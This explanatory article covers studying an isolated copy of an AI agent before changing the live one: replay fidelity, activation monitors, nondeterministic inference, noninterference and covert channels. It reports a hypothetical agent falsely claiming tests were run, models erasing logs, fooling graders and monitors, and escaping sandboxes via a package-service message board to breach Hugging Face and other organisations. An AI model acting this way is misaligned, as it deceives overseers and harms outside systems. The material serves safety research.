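# Studying an external copy of an AI system before changing the running agent

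## What it means to study a copy first

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model picks the next action, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a message, and ordinary software carries it out. People who want to understand or correct an agent can work on it while it runs. They can also save its state, study it on a separate machine, and leave the running agent alone until they know what they want to change. A mistake on the copy wastes some computing time instead of risking the loss of someone's files. Studying a copy first has no settled name. Relevant research comes from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), software testing and computer security.

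### The parts of an agent

The core of an AI agent is a neural network, which consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in most agents they stay fixed afterwards. When text comes in, the network combines it with the weights in a long series of steps, each producing temporary numbers, called activations, that feed into the next. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the weights as implementing algorithms. Developers design the training process but do not write these algorithms, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, which is why those mechanisms need to be studied.

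An agent is more than a model. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a model as something that takes text in, puts text out and stops. The model has no memory between calls. It can write a request to use a tool, but a surrounding program, the harness, has to read the request, run the tool and add the result to the text the model gets next. That text, called the context, also holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the model's earlier reasoning. Anything the agent keeps between sessions is stored outside the model, in files or a database, and the harness puts pieces of it back into the context when they seem relevant.

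A copy of the weights contains the biggest part of the agent, but possibly not the part that matters. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, cites an early result with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. It solved 48.1% of a standard set of programming exercises when it answered directly, and 95.1% when developers wrapped the same model in a loop that let it work through several rounds. Liu concludes that evaluations should cover the whole system of model, tools, memory, permissions, control loop and recovery procedures. A copy should include all of these too. Even then, it leaves out the external repositories, inboxes and databases that the agent has already changed.

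### Record, move, study, decide, change

The procedure starts with a recording, which can be a snapshot of the agent's state at one moment, a log of a past run, or both. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) base their whole approach on the log, which they call the trajectory: the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations in sequence. They argue that many failures show up only in the trajectory, and that any agent can produce one, including an agent built on a closed model whose weights the customer never sees. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a recorder for multi-agent systems. Hooks in the software record each exchange with a model or a tool while still letting the request reach its live destination, and they don't change the agents' logic or scheduling.

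The analysts then move the recording to a machine that has no connection to anything the agent works on, and study it there. Next, they have to decide whether they learned anything, whether it is solid enough to act on, and which part of the agent a change should touch. This step is easy to skip. They could edit a note, add an instruction, change the weights or correct the activations, and these changes have quite different side effects. Deciding to change nothing is also a good outcome. Nothing reaches the running agent until the analysts have made this decision.

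Studying a copy first protects the world from the analysts' mistakes, but not from the original agent. Unless someone pauses it, the original keeps working during the study, writing notes to itself and doing whatever made people suspicious.

### Four arrangements

The claim that analysts "used a copy" can mean four different things, depending on how much of the system runs.

At the least, analysts open the files and run nothing. They can read the agent's notes and instructions like any other text, and they can do arithmetic on the weights. This is by far the safest arrangement, because a file that nobody executes cannot act. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the report of a programme on sabotaged AI models, covers ways to find backdoors by analysing weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, called the trigger. The weights of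 a model with a backdoor are often distributed differently from a clean model's. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning (extra training on narrower material) from its weights afterwards, then finds the strongest directions in the difference. Those directions correlate strongly with the behaviours that the fine-tuning added, and the method needs none of the fine-tuning data. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the other published methods for recovering a trigger all involve running the model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that comparing weights can miss a backdoor that comparing activations or outputs exposes, and vice versa.

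Analysts can study a run after it is over by reading its recorded activations, the temporary numbers the network produced while it worked. They search these for patterns, often with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the activations. Only the probe requires new computation. Developers do look at internals on a large scale. For example, Anthropic's published safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model has a section on monitoring internal activations across transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for a score. If a team has saved only the text of a run, it must push that text through the weights again to get the activations back, which already amounts to a small replay.

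In an actual replay, the copy runs with its tools switched off. The analysts feed it the recorded inputs and, wherever the original called a tool, the recorded answer. They can then change one thing and see what the model does differently, which they can't learn from reading the record alone. If the altered copy requests something the original never did, the record holds no answer, and the analysts must stop there or invent one. Even an unaltered replay may differ from the original run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that models on a provider's shared servers give varying results even at settings that should remove all randomness, because the arithmetic depends on how the server groups requests. The paper therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones and does not promise a perfect repeat. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed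 did replay exactly.

Finally, analysts can give the copy working tools inside a sealed environment. Liu describes a benchmark that does this with shells, browsers, file systems, email and calendars in isolated containers. The copy can pursue a task to the end, through situations that nobody recorded. Its actions have real effects inside the container but none outside it, unless the isolation fails, as it sometimes does.

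Real studies do not always fit one of the four. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, and executed the agents' recorded code again in containers without network access. They made no new model calls, so the copy consisted of the agent's world and its past actions. With the declared settings restored, 42 of the 71 runs matched the originals on printed output, database changes and test verdict. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised that to 68. Most of the difference was in the printed output, since the number of runs that matched on database changes and verdict rose only from 66 to 70. In one case the two reconstructions also had identical database contents, but when each received the same password-reset request, they returned the same reply and wrote different rows. Whether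 the copy "matched" therefore depended on what they compared and what they did with it next. The study covers only one old version of one simulated environment, so the percentages mean little elsewhere.

### Where the idea came from

Proposals to test an AI somewhere harmless are older than today's language models. In 2012, Bill Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* proposed a system for simulating AI designs to find their risks before anyone built them. A learning program observes the world without acting and looks for the best explanation of the history *h* that it has observed. It favors explanations that are short and make the history likely, choosing the candidate program *q* with the largest value of P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the program's length in bits. The chosen program becomes a simulated world. A proposed agent then acts in that world, always choosing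 the action with the highest expected value by its own measure of success, and the designers inspect the futures that result.

These futures show what the agent would try to bring about if its learned model of the world were right. Hibbard does not claim they would be accurate, but they may be enough to reveal a bad goal. He also requires that nobody look at a simulation until it has finished. Otherwise, an agent whose world model includes the simulation could offer the people watching a bribe, promising to work for them outside if they improve its results inside. Hibbard therefore sets the agent's measure of success to zero after the simulation ends, so that the agent has nothing to gain from the offer by the time anyone reads it. He does not claim to have settled the matter, and he sees the greatest risk in the human users, who might be tempted to connect the system to the real world for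 their own benefit. The proposal remained mathematical, with no running agent to copy.

Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The "big red button" is too late*, argue that an emergency off-switch helps only once something has visibly gone wrong. They propose adding a software layer underneath a working AI system, out of its reach, that tests the system at random intervals. For each test, the layer adjusts a simulation to match the system's surroundings until both momentarily give the same sensor readings. It then saves the system, clones it and starts the clone inside the simulation, while the original keeps running. The simulation presents the clone with situations that have a right answer. One of their examples is a rescue robot that earns credit for every wounded person it reports and has learned to wound healthy people so that it can report more. The layer discards the clone if it passes and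 shuts down both the clone and the original if it fails.

The test must be hidden from both the clone and the original. If the original knows about the tests, it can learn to tell them from ordinary work. If the clone recognises a test, it can behave well just for that test, and the original, being the same system, could then do the same next time. Arnold and Scheutz give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers built cars that cut their emissions when they detected an inspection. Arnold and Scheutz also say that passing the test guarantees nothing.

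This is much the same as the procedure above, with two differences. Arnold and Scheutz treat the AI as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs. They also don't use what they learn from the clone to change the original, except that they may shut it down. They count this as an advantage because the original cannot learn anything about the tests from their results. Analysts who use a test to edit the running agent lose some of that advantage.

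The idea of looking inside a model comes from interpretability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written in 2019 by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation. Olah ranked auditing highest among the uses of interpretability. Hubinger calls it a mulligan, golf's term for a free second shot. Before deployment, developers use every tool they have to see what the model learned, and if they find something dangerous, they discard the model and train another. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher then had to find the alteration by examining only the network's internals, without looking at its errors.

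Hubinger says this works as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. If a model could arrange its internals to look harmless, a clean audit would be expected whether or not the model was safe, so the audit could not show whether it was. Auditing of this kind has nevertheless entered practice since then. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a safety evaluation that included mechanistic interpretability tools "for the first time".

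Olah's more radical idea was "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, never let it act, and open it up to read what it had learned. People would then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Olah likes to use Google Translate as an example. A microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge inside the system, not only its translations. Sharkey and colleagues list several small successes, including chess concepts that researchers extracted from the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Studying a copy adopts half of the idea, because analysts can treat the copy as an object they only look at, while the agent it came from continues to act.

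### A coding agent that skips its tests

In a hypothetical case, a software company uses a coding agent to fix reported bugs. The company runs the model on its own machines, so it has the weights and can save the activations. The agent can read and edit files, run commands and run the project's tests, and it keeps a file of notes that the harness loads at the start of each session. Its instructions tell it to run the tests before it reports a bug as fixed. It usually does, but in some runs it reports success even though the log contains no test run.

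The company's analysts go through the logs and the saved activations. At each layer of the network, the activations for each piece of text form a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. A direction is another list, *d*, with the same number of entries, which the analysts scale to be a vector of length one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a number, *h* · *d*, that measures how active the direction is at that point. The analysts suspect one direction because it seems to be active when the agent skips the tests.

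They would like to damp it by replacing *h* with *h* − *α*(*h* · *d*)*d* while the model runs. Setting *α* to 0 changes nothing, setting it to 1 removes the direction completely, and values in between weaken it. This is closely related to activation steering, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs.

So far the analysts have changed nothing in the running agent, which is still closing bug reports. They could be wrong in several ways. The direction might track something harmless that often accompanies skipped tests, such as the edit being very small. The agent might skip the tests whenever its context includes a note from an earlier session that the test suite takes forty minutes. Deleting that note would then do more good than any change to the activations. Or the direction might cause the skipping but also cause something the company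 likes, such as not running pointless commands.

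## What must be recorded for the copy to match the original

To tell these explanations apart, the analysts need a copy that does what the agent did, including in the runs where it skipped the tests. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a protocol for rerunning agents that use tools, what the recorder has to keep depends on the level at which people compare two runs. If only messages and actions have to match, a good log provides much of what they need. The direction *d* is inside the network, so these analysts also need the activations to match.

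### What determines the next step

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. At each step, the network processes the tokens in its context and computes a score for each possible next token. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The following can affect which token it picks or what happens afterward.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
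|---|---|
| Weights, with their exact version | The copy is a different model, which may behave the same on most inputs and differently on the ones under study. |
| Exact tokens of every model call | The network computes different activations, even if the text looks the same to a person. |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tool descriptions | The copy lacks rules that applied to the original, such as the rule to run the tests. |
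| Sampling settings and random seed | The software picks different tokens from the same scores. |
| Cached attention values | The analysts must compute them again, which takes time and can change the last digits. |
| Stored memory | The copy starts without the note that may have caused the behaviour. |
| Tool results | The copy has to call the tool again and gets today's answer. |
| Outside files and databases | The copy's commands act on the wrong version of the project. |
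| Harness code and its settings | The copy gets a context that the harness assembled or shortened differently. |

Most agent recorders work at the level of calls. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe one that saves each model call, tool call and routing decision with its input, its output and details such as the model version. Replaying a step is faithful as long as its output depends only on the recorded input, which is not the case for a tool that checks a clock or queries a database. Recording takes about 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per step, but Chawla and Koul measured this on six tiny agents with a simulated model, and real contexts are much longer.

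The tokens are easy to get wrong because a chat transcript leaves out the markers that the harness puts around messages and doesn't show whether the harness dropped or shortened old ones. The same message can appear in twenty model calls with different text before it each time, which changes the activations, so the recorder has to save the full token sequence for every call. Saving the full sequence can conflict with protecting privacy. Chronicle sensibly removes secrets before it stores anything, but a network that processes the redacted text no longer computes what the original computed.

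A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that saving the seed does not guarantee that either a remote service or a local program will repeat itself. The protocol also calls for recording the sampling settings that the software sent to the provider, alongside the ones the user requested. On a busy server, a request can also change its place among the others being processed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, attach the random number generator's state to the request so that it draws the same numbers wherever it ends up.

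*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that stores a checkpoint of the agent's working folder and later restores the files from it without rerunning the old commands. The checkpoint does not cover remote services.

*Repair or Resample?* describes what is required for a copy to match the original's behaviour. The code and configuration have to stay the same, and the recorder has to capture every response and scheduling decision that affects the agents. Before the recorder returns a saved answer, it checks that the request matches the one that originally received it. Memory addresses, network delays and clock times can differ. Replaying a run this way reproduces the agents' messages, decisions and order of events, which is enough for many debugging jobs, but it does not show whether the activations match.

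### Storing activations or computing them again

Saving the activations of a whole run takes a lot of space. Take an illustrative model with 80 layers, where the activations at each layer are a list of 8,192 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes. Saving one list per layer requires

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB, for every token. A run of 100,000 tokens comes to about 131 GB. The token numbers for the same run, at 4 bytes each, take up 0.4 MB. And the 131 GB is incomplete, since each layer computes several other lists on the way to its result. Analysts who know in advance that they need one layer can get by with 1.6 GB.

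An alternative is to save the tokens and the weights and compute the activations later. COAI's *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, a proposal that nobody has yet tested as a system, recommends this for routine work, with full recording only for moments that a monitor flags as suspicious. The analysts feed the copy the tokens that the original produced, so the sampling settings and the seed do not affect the result. This is also faster than the original run, because a network can process many known tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

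Recomputing activations from the saved tokens lets analysts examine quantities that nobody thought to save, but it requires the original weights. If the company has overwritten them, only the saved activations remain. Saved activations are also what the original computed, while recomputed values will usually be close but often not identical. It makes sense to keep the tokens for every run and the activations for a small sample, so that analysts can check the recomputed values against the sample.

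### Why the same input can give different results

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose one keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition can therefore change the answer, and a neural network adds thousands of numbers at a time.

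In September 2025, Horace He argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the order varies mainly because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Many people had assumed that the cause was parallel processors finishing at unpredictable moments, but a graphics chip that multiplies the same two tables of numbers a thousand times gets exactly the same result every time. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect of the batch with a list of four numbers. If the list is alone in the batch, the chip splits it between two processors, which add up half each and then combine the two sums. If there are four lists, each processor adds up whole lists. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of this user's result.

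LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names changing batch sizes as the largest source of variation. The batch can matter even more in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. According to *DiFR* (2025), the other requests in the batch can affect which ones a token passes through.

A difference in the last digits usually changes nothing visible, but it matters when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead of "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. From that word on, the two answers had different contexts and could diverge further.

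Horace He asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, with the software always picking the most probable token. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers.

Long chains of reasoning make this worse. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, again always picking the most probable token. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. Models that answered without long reasoning varied much less. An agent's tools also amplify the differences. Changing one word in a command can change the tool's result,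 and every later step builds on that result. If a copy of the coding agent runs freely from the start and runs its tests this time, the analysts have learned very little. They would have to repeat the run many times and count how often the copy skips its tests.

### What deterministic inference achieves and costs

He solved this by rewriting the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first rewritten version took 55, and an improved version took 42.

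Zhao and colleagues found that this method could reduce a server's throughput by up to 74% on large models. Their system, CoRun, keeps most of the fast operations and pads every batch to the same shape with dummy entries during generation. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the fixed-order operations and 32.6 with CoRun. Yuan and colleagues instead do the arithmetic with 32 bits per number rather than the usual 16. This removed nearly all of the variation in their tests, but it doesn't guarantee identical results because some rounding remains.

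Widely used serving software now has deterministic modes, but they don't always give identical results across runs. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the complete lists of token scores from repeated runs, bit by bit. They tested four deterministic set-ups, two from vLLM and two from SGLang. With the model Llama3.1-8B, three of the four matched in every comparison, but with Gemma3-4B, all four showed mismatches in every category of test.

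One of these tests closely resembles what analysts do when they recompute activations. Qin and colleagues had a model generate a response token by token, then fed the same tokens into a separate copy as known text and compared the scores at each position. With ordinary vLLM, the scores matched exactly at 53 of 384 positions for Llama and 5 of 384 for Gemma. In the deterministic set-ups with Gemma, the number of matches ranged from 3 to 192. The test counts a single differing bit as a mismatch, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are.

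Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a serving program that passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they supply a machine-checked proof for much of its design. Vosti is slower than ordinary serving, runs on a single chip and does not handle mixture-of-experts models. Neither Vosti nor CoRun is guaranteed to produce identical results on a different type of chip.

A deterministic mode helps only if it was on during the original run. If analysts turn it on only for the copy, the copy's runs will match each other but may not match the original. The company would therefore have to accept slower service every day, before it knew whether there would be anything to investigate. This is probably not justified for reading activations, because the recorded tokens already keep the copy on the same sequence as the original, leaving only rounding differences. It is easier to justify for rerunning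 an agent from an earlier point to see what it chooses.

### How much a monitor loses on a rebuilt run

Whether these differences matter depends on what analysts want to read from the activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They trained monitors to judge whether something in the input had changed a model's answer. In one task, four models read anecdotes from an online forum and decided whether the writer was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In the other task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change with a planted note saying a human had already approved it, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. Only the two smaller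 models were used in the second task, because the larger ones accepted nearly everything or rejected nearly everything.

The monitor was a small set of extra weights that Oldfield and colleagues attached to the model and switched on only after the model had answered. It used the cached attention values, the numbers a network keeps for earlier tokens so that it does not have to process them again. They trained some monitors on the original computation and others on one of three altered versions: a paraphrase of the input, the same text packed into a single message, or an exact transcript with an added instruction saying it was a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

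The monitors were compared by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case where the hint changed the answer than to a random case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. On the forum task, monitors with the original computation scored between 0.96 and 0.98, and those with the repackaged text scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered scores more, to between 0.87 and 0.91. Across both tasks, the original's advantage over the strongest altered version was at most 0.014. The advantage was larger in cases where paraphrasing the input changed whether the hint or note made a difference, so the original computation is worth having in some cases even though its average advantage is small.

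The altered versions are harsher than an ordinary replay. Oldfield and colleagues also rebuilt the cache by running the exact recorded tokens through the same model, and compared training on the rebuilt cache with training on the live one. Performance was almost identical over five training runs with Qwen3-14B, the only model they used for this check. They kept the batch size at one and used the same software versions, number format and method of computing attention.

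This helps anyone who cannot store 131 GB per run, but it covers a narrow case. The models gave one-token answers with their reasoning switched off, so there was almost no token-by-token generation to reproduce. An agent that writes for hours would be a harder test. Two monitors can also perform equally well on average but disagree about the particular run that analysts care about. Each monitor was also trained and tested on the same kind of computation, so a probe trained on live activations and then used on a rebuilt run, or the other way round, might do worse. For the direction *d*, the coding company would do best to save that one layer's activations during a few live runs and compare *h* · *d* with the value from the replay.

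### When a snapshot goes out of date

A snapshot is accurate only for the moment when someone took it, and the agent's memory can change within minutes. Suppose the analysts copy the coding agent on Monday, and on Tuesday it saves the note that the test suite takes forty minutes. Experiments on Monday's copy will correctly show that notes had nothing to do with the skipped tests on Monday, but they can't show whether the new note affects them now.

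Each token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so editing one line near the top of the system prompt can alter everything that follows. The edit also invalidates the cached values after that line, so Vosti reuses cached values only when all the preceding tokens match exactly.

New weights are the worst case because they cause no visible error. After further training, the activation vector *h* still has the same number of entries, so *h* · *d* still gives a number, but the direction *d* may now track something else or nothing. If the provider of a hosted model replaces the weights and keeps the name, a customer may not learn of the change.

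Some recorders detect some of the changes made to an agent after it was recorded. Chronicle flags a recording as needing replacement when the updated agent performs a recorded step more or fewer times than before, but not when it performs the same steps in a different order. A more dependable method is to save a fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each of the weights, the system prompt, the memory and the harness code, and to log the time of each change. The analysts can then see which part has changed since the snapshot and repeat the experiments that depended on it. They will need the same fingerprints again before they apply any change to the running agent.

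## What separation protects and where it fails

With the fingerprints saved, the analysts can move the copy to its own machine and start experimenting. They expect nothing they do there to affect the running agent. Computer security has an exact version of this expectation, called noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for any system that several people or programs share.

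### Noninterference

Think of the running agent, the copy and everything around them as one big machine. Its history is a list of steps, *w*, where each step consists of a command and whoever gave it. *G* is the study side, meaning the analysts, the copy and any software they use on it. *u* is anyone who receives the running agent's output, such as a programmer waiting for a bug fix. *P*(*w*) is the same history with every step by a member of *G* crossed out, and *V*(*u*, *w*) is what *u* sees after the history *w*. The study side does not interfere with *u* if

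*V*(*u*, *w*) = *V*(*u*, *P*(*w*)) for every possible history *w*.

Suppose a programmer reports a bug, an analyst removes the direction *d* from the copy, the altered copy deletes a folder, and the programmer reports a second bug. Leaving the study out of this sequence leaves only the two bug reports. If the formula holds, the programmer gets the same two fixes with or without the study, even if the copy wipes its whole machine.

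Goguen and Meseguer's machine has no randomness, so a fair comparison has to give the running agent the same random draws in both histories. The requirement is still very strict. If the copy and the agent share a server, the copy's requests change how the agent's requests are batched, which occasionally changes a word of the agent's output. The formula then no longer holds, though nobody would call this an attack. The company can avoid the problem by giving the copy its own chips.

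Noninterference is hard to test because it must hold for every possible history. A tester can watch for a forbidden action, such as a write to the wrong folder, but testing noninterference means comparing two histories, at least one of which never happened, and the number of such pairs is unlimited. Goguen and Meseguer therefore suggest proving it by working through the system's commands. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, sets a related target for such proofs, which is that each user of a shared computer should see exactly what a private computer would show. But a proof about a design may not hold for the finished system because, according to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, security properties tend to get lost when developers turn a design into a working system step by step. Disconnecting the study machine from everything else is cruder, but most companies would probably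 find it more convincing than a proof.

The formula covers only the copy's effect on the running agent. The agent affects the copy a great deal, since the analysts make the copy from it. The guarantee also begins only after the snapshot, because taking it may pause or slow the agent.

The protection ends when the analysts use what they found. If they install the damping of *d* in the running agent, that is a step by a member of *G*, and the programmer then sees more test runs. Crossing out this step restores the old agent, so the two sides of the formula differ. They should differ, because a study would be pointless if its findings could never change the agent.

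For cases like this, Goguen and Meseguer have a weaker rule called channel control. The company chooses a set of permitted commands, *A*, which here might contain only "install a reviewed change". Removing all of *G*'s steps except those in *A* must not change what *u* sees. The copy can influence the reviewers, and the reviewers can influence the agent, but the copy has no direct path to the agent. In *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, Reid attributes what he considers the accepted treatment of such arrangements to a 1992 report by Rushby.

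The weaker rule removes the experiments but keeps the installation that followed from them, as if the analysts would have installed the same change anyway. It therefore guarantees that influence passes through the review, but not that the reviewers judge well. A mistaken finding satisfies the rule, and so does a misleading report that the copy itself wrote.

### What the separate machine prevents

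Many of the accidents that separation prevents are simple mistakes, such as an analyst with two windows open typing a command into the wrong one and editing the live agent's notes. This cannot happen if the analysts' study account cannot write to the live system and has read-only access to the original files. The operating system should enforce these limits, because a rule against touching the original works only while everyone remembers it.

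File permissions alone don't prevent irreversible damage. The company can restore a deleted folder from a backup, but it can't take back an email or a payment, so the study machine should have no network connection. Where the copy would use an inbox or a payment service, the analysts can give it a stand-in that accepts requests and sends nothing.

Whether the study interrupts service depends mostly on computing capacity. If the analysts repeat a run 1,000 times to count how often the copy skips its tests, they need chips that no customer is waiting to use.

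Experiments also spoil evidence. If an analyst deletes the note about the forty-minute test suite and learns nothing from the deletion, they will want to restore it. It is best to keep the original recording in write-once storage and experiment on duplicates. The recorder should also be out of the agent's reach. OpenAI found that models in its training and tests sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating, though none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

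An agent can also learn from experiments on itself. If the analysts damp *d* in the live agent on some days, the agent may write a note that it keeps running the tests for no clear reason, and the harness will load that note in later sessions. A one-way transfer prevents this because recordings leave the live system and nothing comes back. Special network hardware can enforce this, and carrying disks to the study machine without ever bringing one back achieves much the same.

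### The connections that remain

A completely isolated machine is awkward to work with, and analysts soon want software packages, shared folders and a way to send out results. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) named the problem of running a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. In his example, a customer runs someone else's program on private data and does not want the data to reach the program's owner.

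Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds. The program can write to storage that the owner reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, by encoding a few bits in the amount. Or it can use what he calls a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. For example, the program can alternate between heavy and light computing, and another program on the same computer can work out the message from how much the computer slows down.

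A confined program can leak information through storage even if it may only read files. Some systems block writes to a file while another program has it open for reading. The confined program can send the owner one bit by opening or closing a file, which makes the owner's attempts to write fail or succeed. Two more files, used the same way, let the sender and receiver stay synchronized.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it safely, but Lampson considers this rule quite impractical. He instead requires that any program a confined program calls be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. He doubts that there is a rigorous way to find every channel through which secrets could leak from a system of even moderate complexity. Analysts studying a copy also have to worry that it could influence the live system through the same channels.

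At the coding company, separation is most likely to fail through shared storage. Suppose the copy and the running agent use the same cache of test results. When the copy runs the test suite, its results go into the cache, and the running agent's next test run takes two minutes instead of forty. Because testing is now faster, the agent stops skipping its tests. The analysts have changed the behaviour they were trying to explain, and they may not notice how.

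Information about a study can also reach the agent more slowly, through training data. If the analysts store their report in a folder that later supplies training text, the next version of the agent may learn how the company tests it. The company can label its study records and keep them out of training, but it loses that control when it publishes them. Anthropic released one transcript from the incidents described below so that other researchers could analyse it, which also made the text available to anyone who collects training data.

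Recorded text can also influence whoever reads it, and often the reader is another AI model, because companies record far more than people can read. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that the monitors would have missed the incident that most worried the company. The reasoning persuaded the monitor that the model was in a simulation and doing no real harm. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that another OpenAI model tried to trick AI graders with fake notes. An AI analyst that can only return a verdict can, at worst, return a wrong one. But if it can also run commands or edit the live agent's instructions, text in the recording could lead it to do so, and the company has to confine the analyst as well as the copy.

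People connect the copy to the live agent even when the machines are not connected. After a week studying the copy, an analyst may reword the live agent's instructions without thinking of this as applying a finding. Someone may also move a file that the copy wrote off the study machine. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. On a study machine with no network, scripts like these would be harmless until somebody ran them elsewhere.

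### When the copy has tools

A copy with working tools is itself an agent. It has the original's skills, but if the analysts copied only the model, it may lack some restraints that were in the harness or system prompt. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during one security test by a factor of more than 100.

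In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models under test had reached real systems. The companies were measuring the models' capabilities, and the models were not copies of agents in service. But the companies had given them working tools inside environments that were supposed to be sealed. The most ambitious way to study a copy uses the same setup.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. It could install software through an OpenAI-hosted package service that had limited internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents used this service as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

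They were looking for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, so the boundary between its research and its products apparently held even though the sandbox failed to contain them.

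Lampson warned about something very close to this. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could call a program that had one, and nobody had confined that program tightly enough.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a security test in which agents were using the package service in this way, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use took down the package service. Staff took it offline and preserved its storage before rebuilding it. This was the right order for keeping evidence, because the rebuild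 wiped the message board.

Three days after the staff took the service offline, agents built a new board. They had trained while the old one existed, which OpenAI thinks probably made the idea more obvious to them, and cleaning the server did not change what was already in the weights.

OpenAI found that its models were especially prone to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected did not work, which matters particularly to anyone moving a copy to an isolated machine. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In the later case that Kovacs reports, a model wrote its own network code and tried to reach the internet after its approved connection failed.

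A copy of a working agent will repeatedly find services missing because the analysts removed them. Isolation can therefore encourage the behaviour it is meant to contain. Analysts can at least tell the copy what is missing and give it an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs that the company began after OpenAI's announcement. In six of the runs, models had reached the internet and then broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that ran the test environments, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out.

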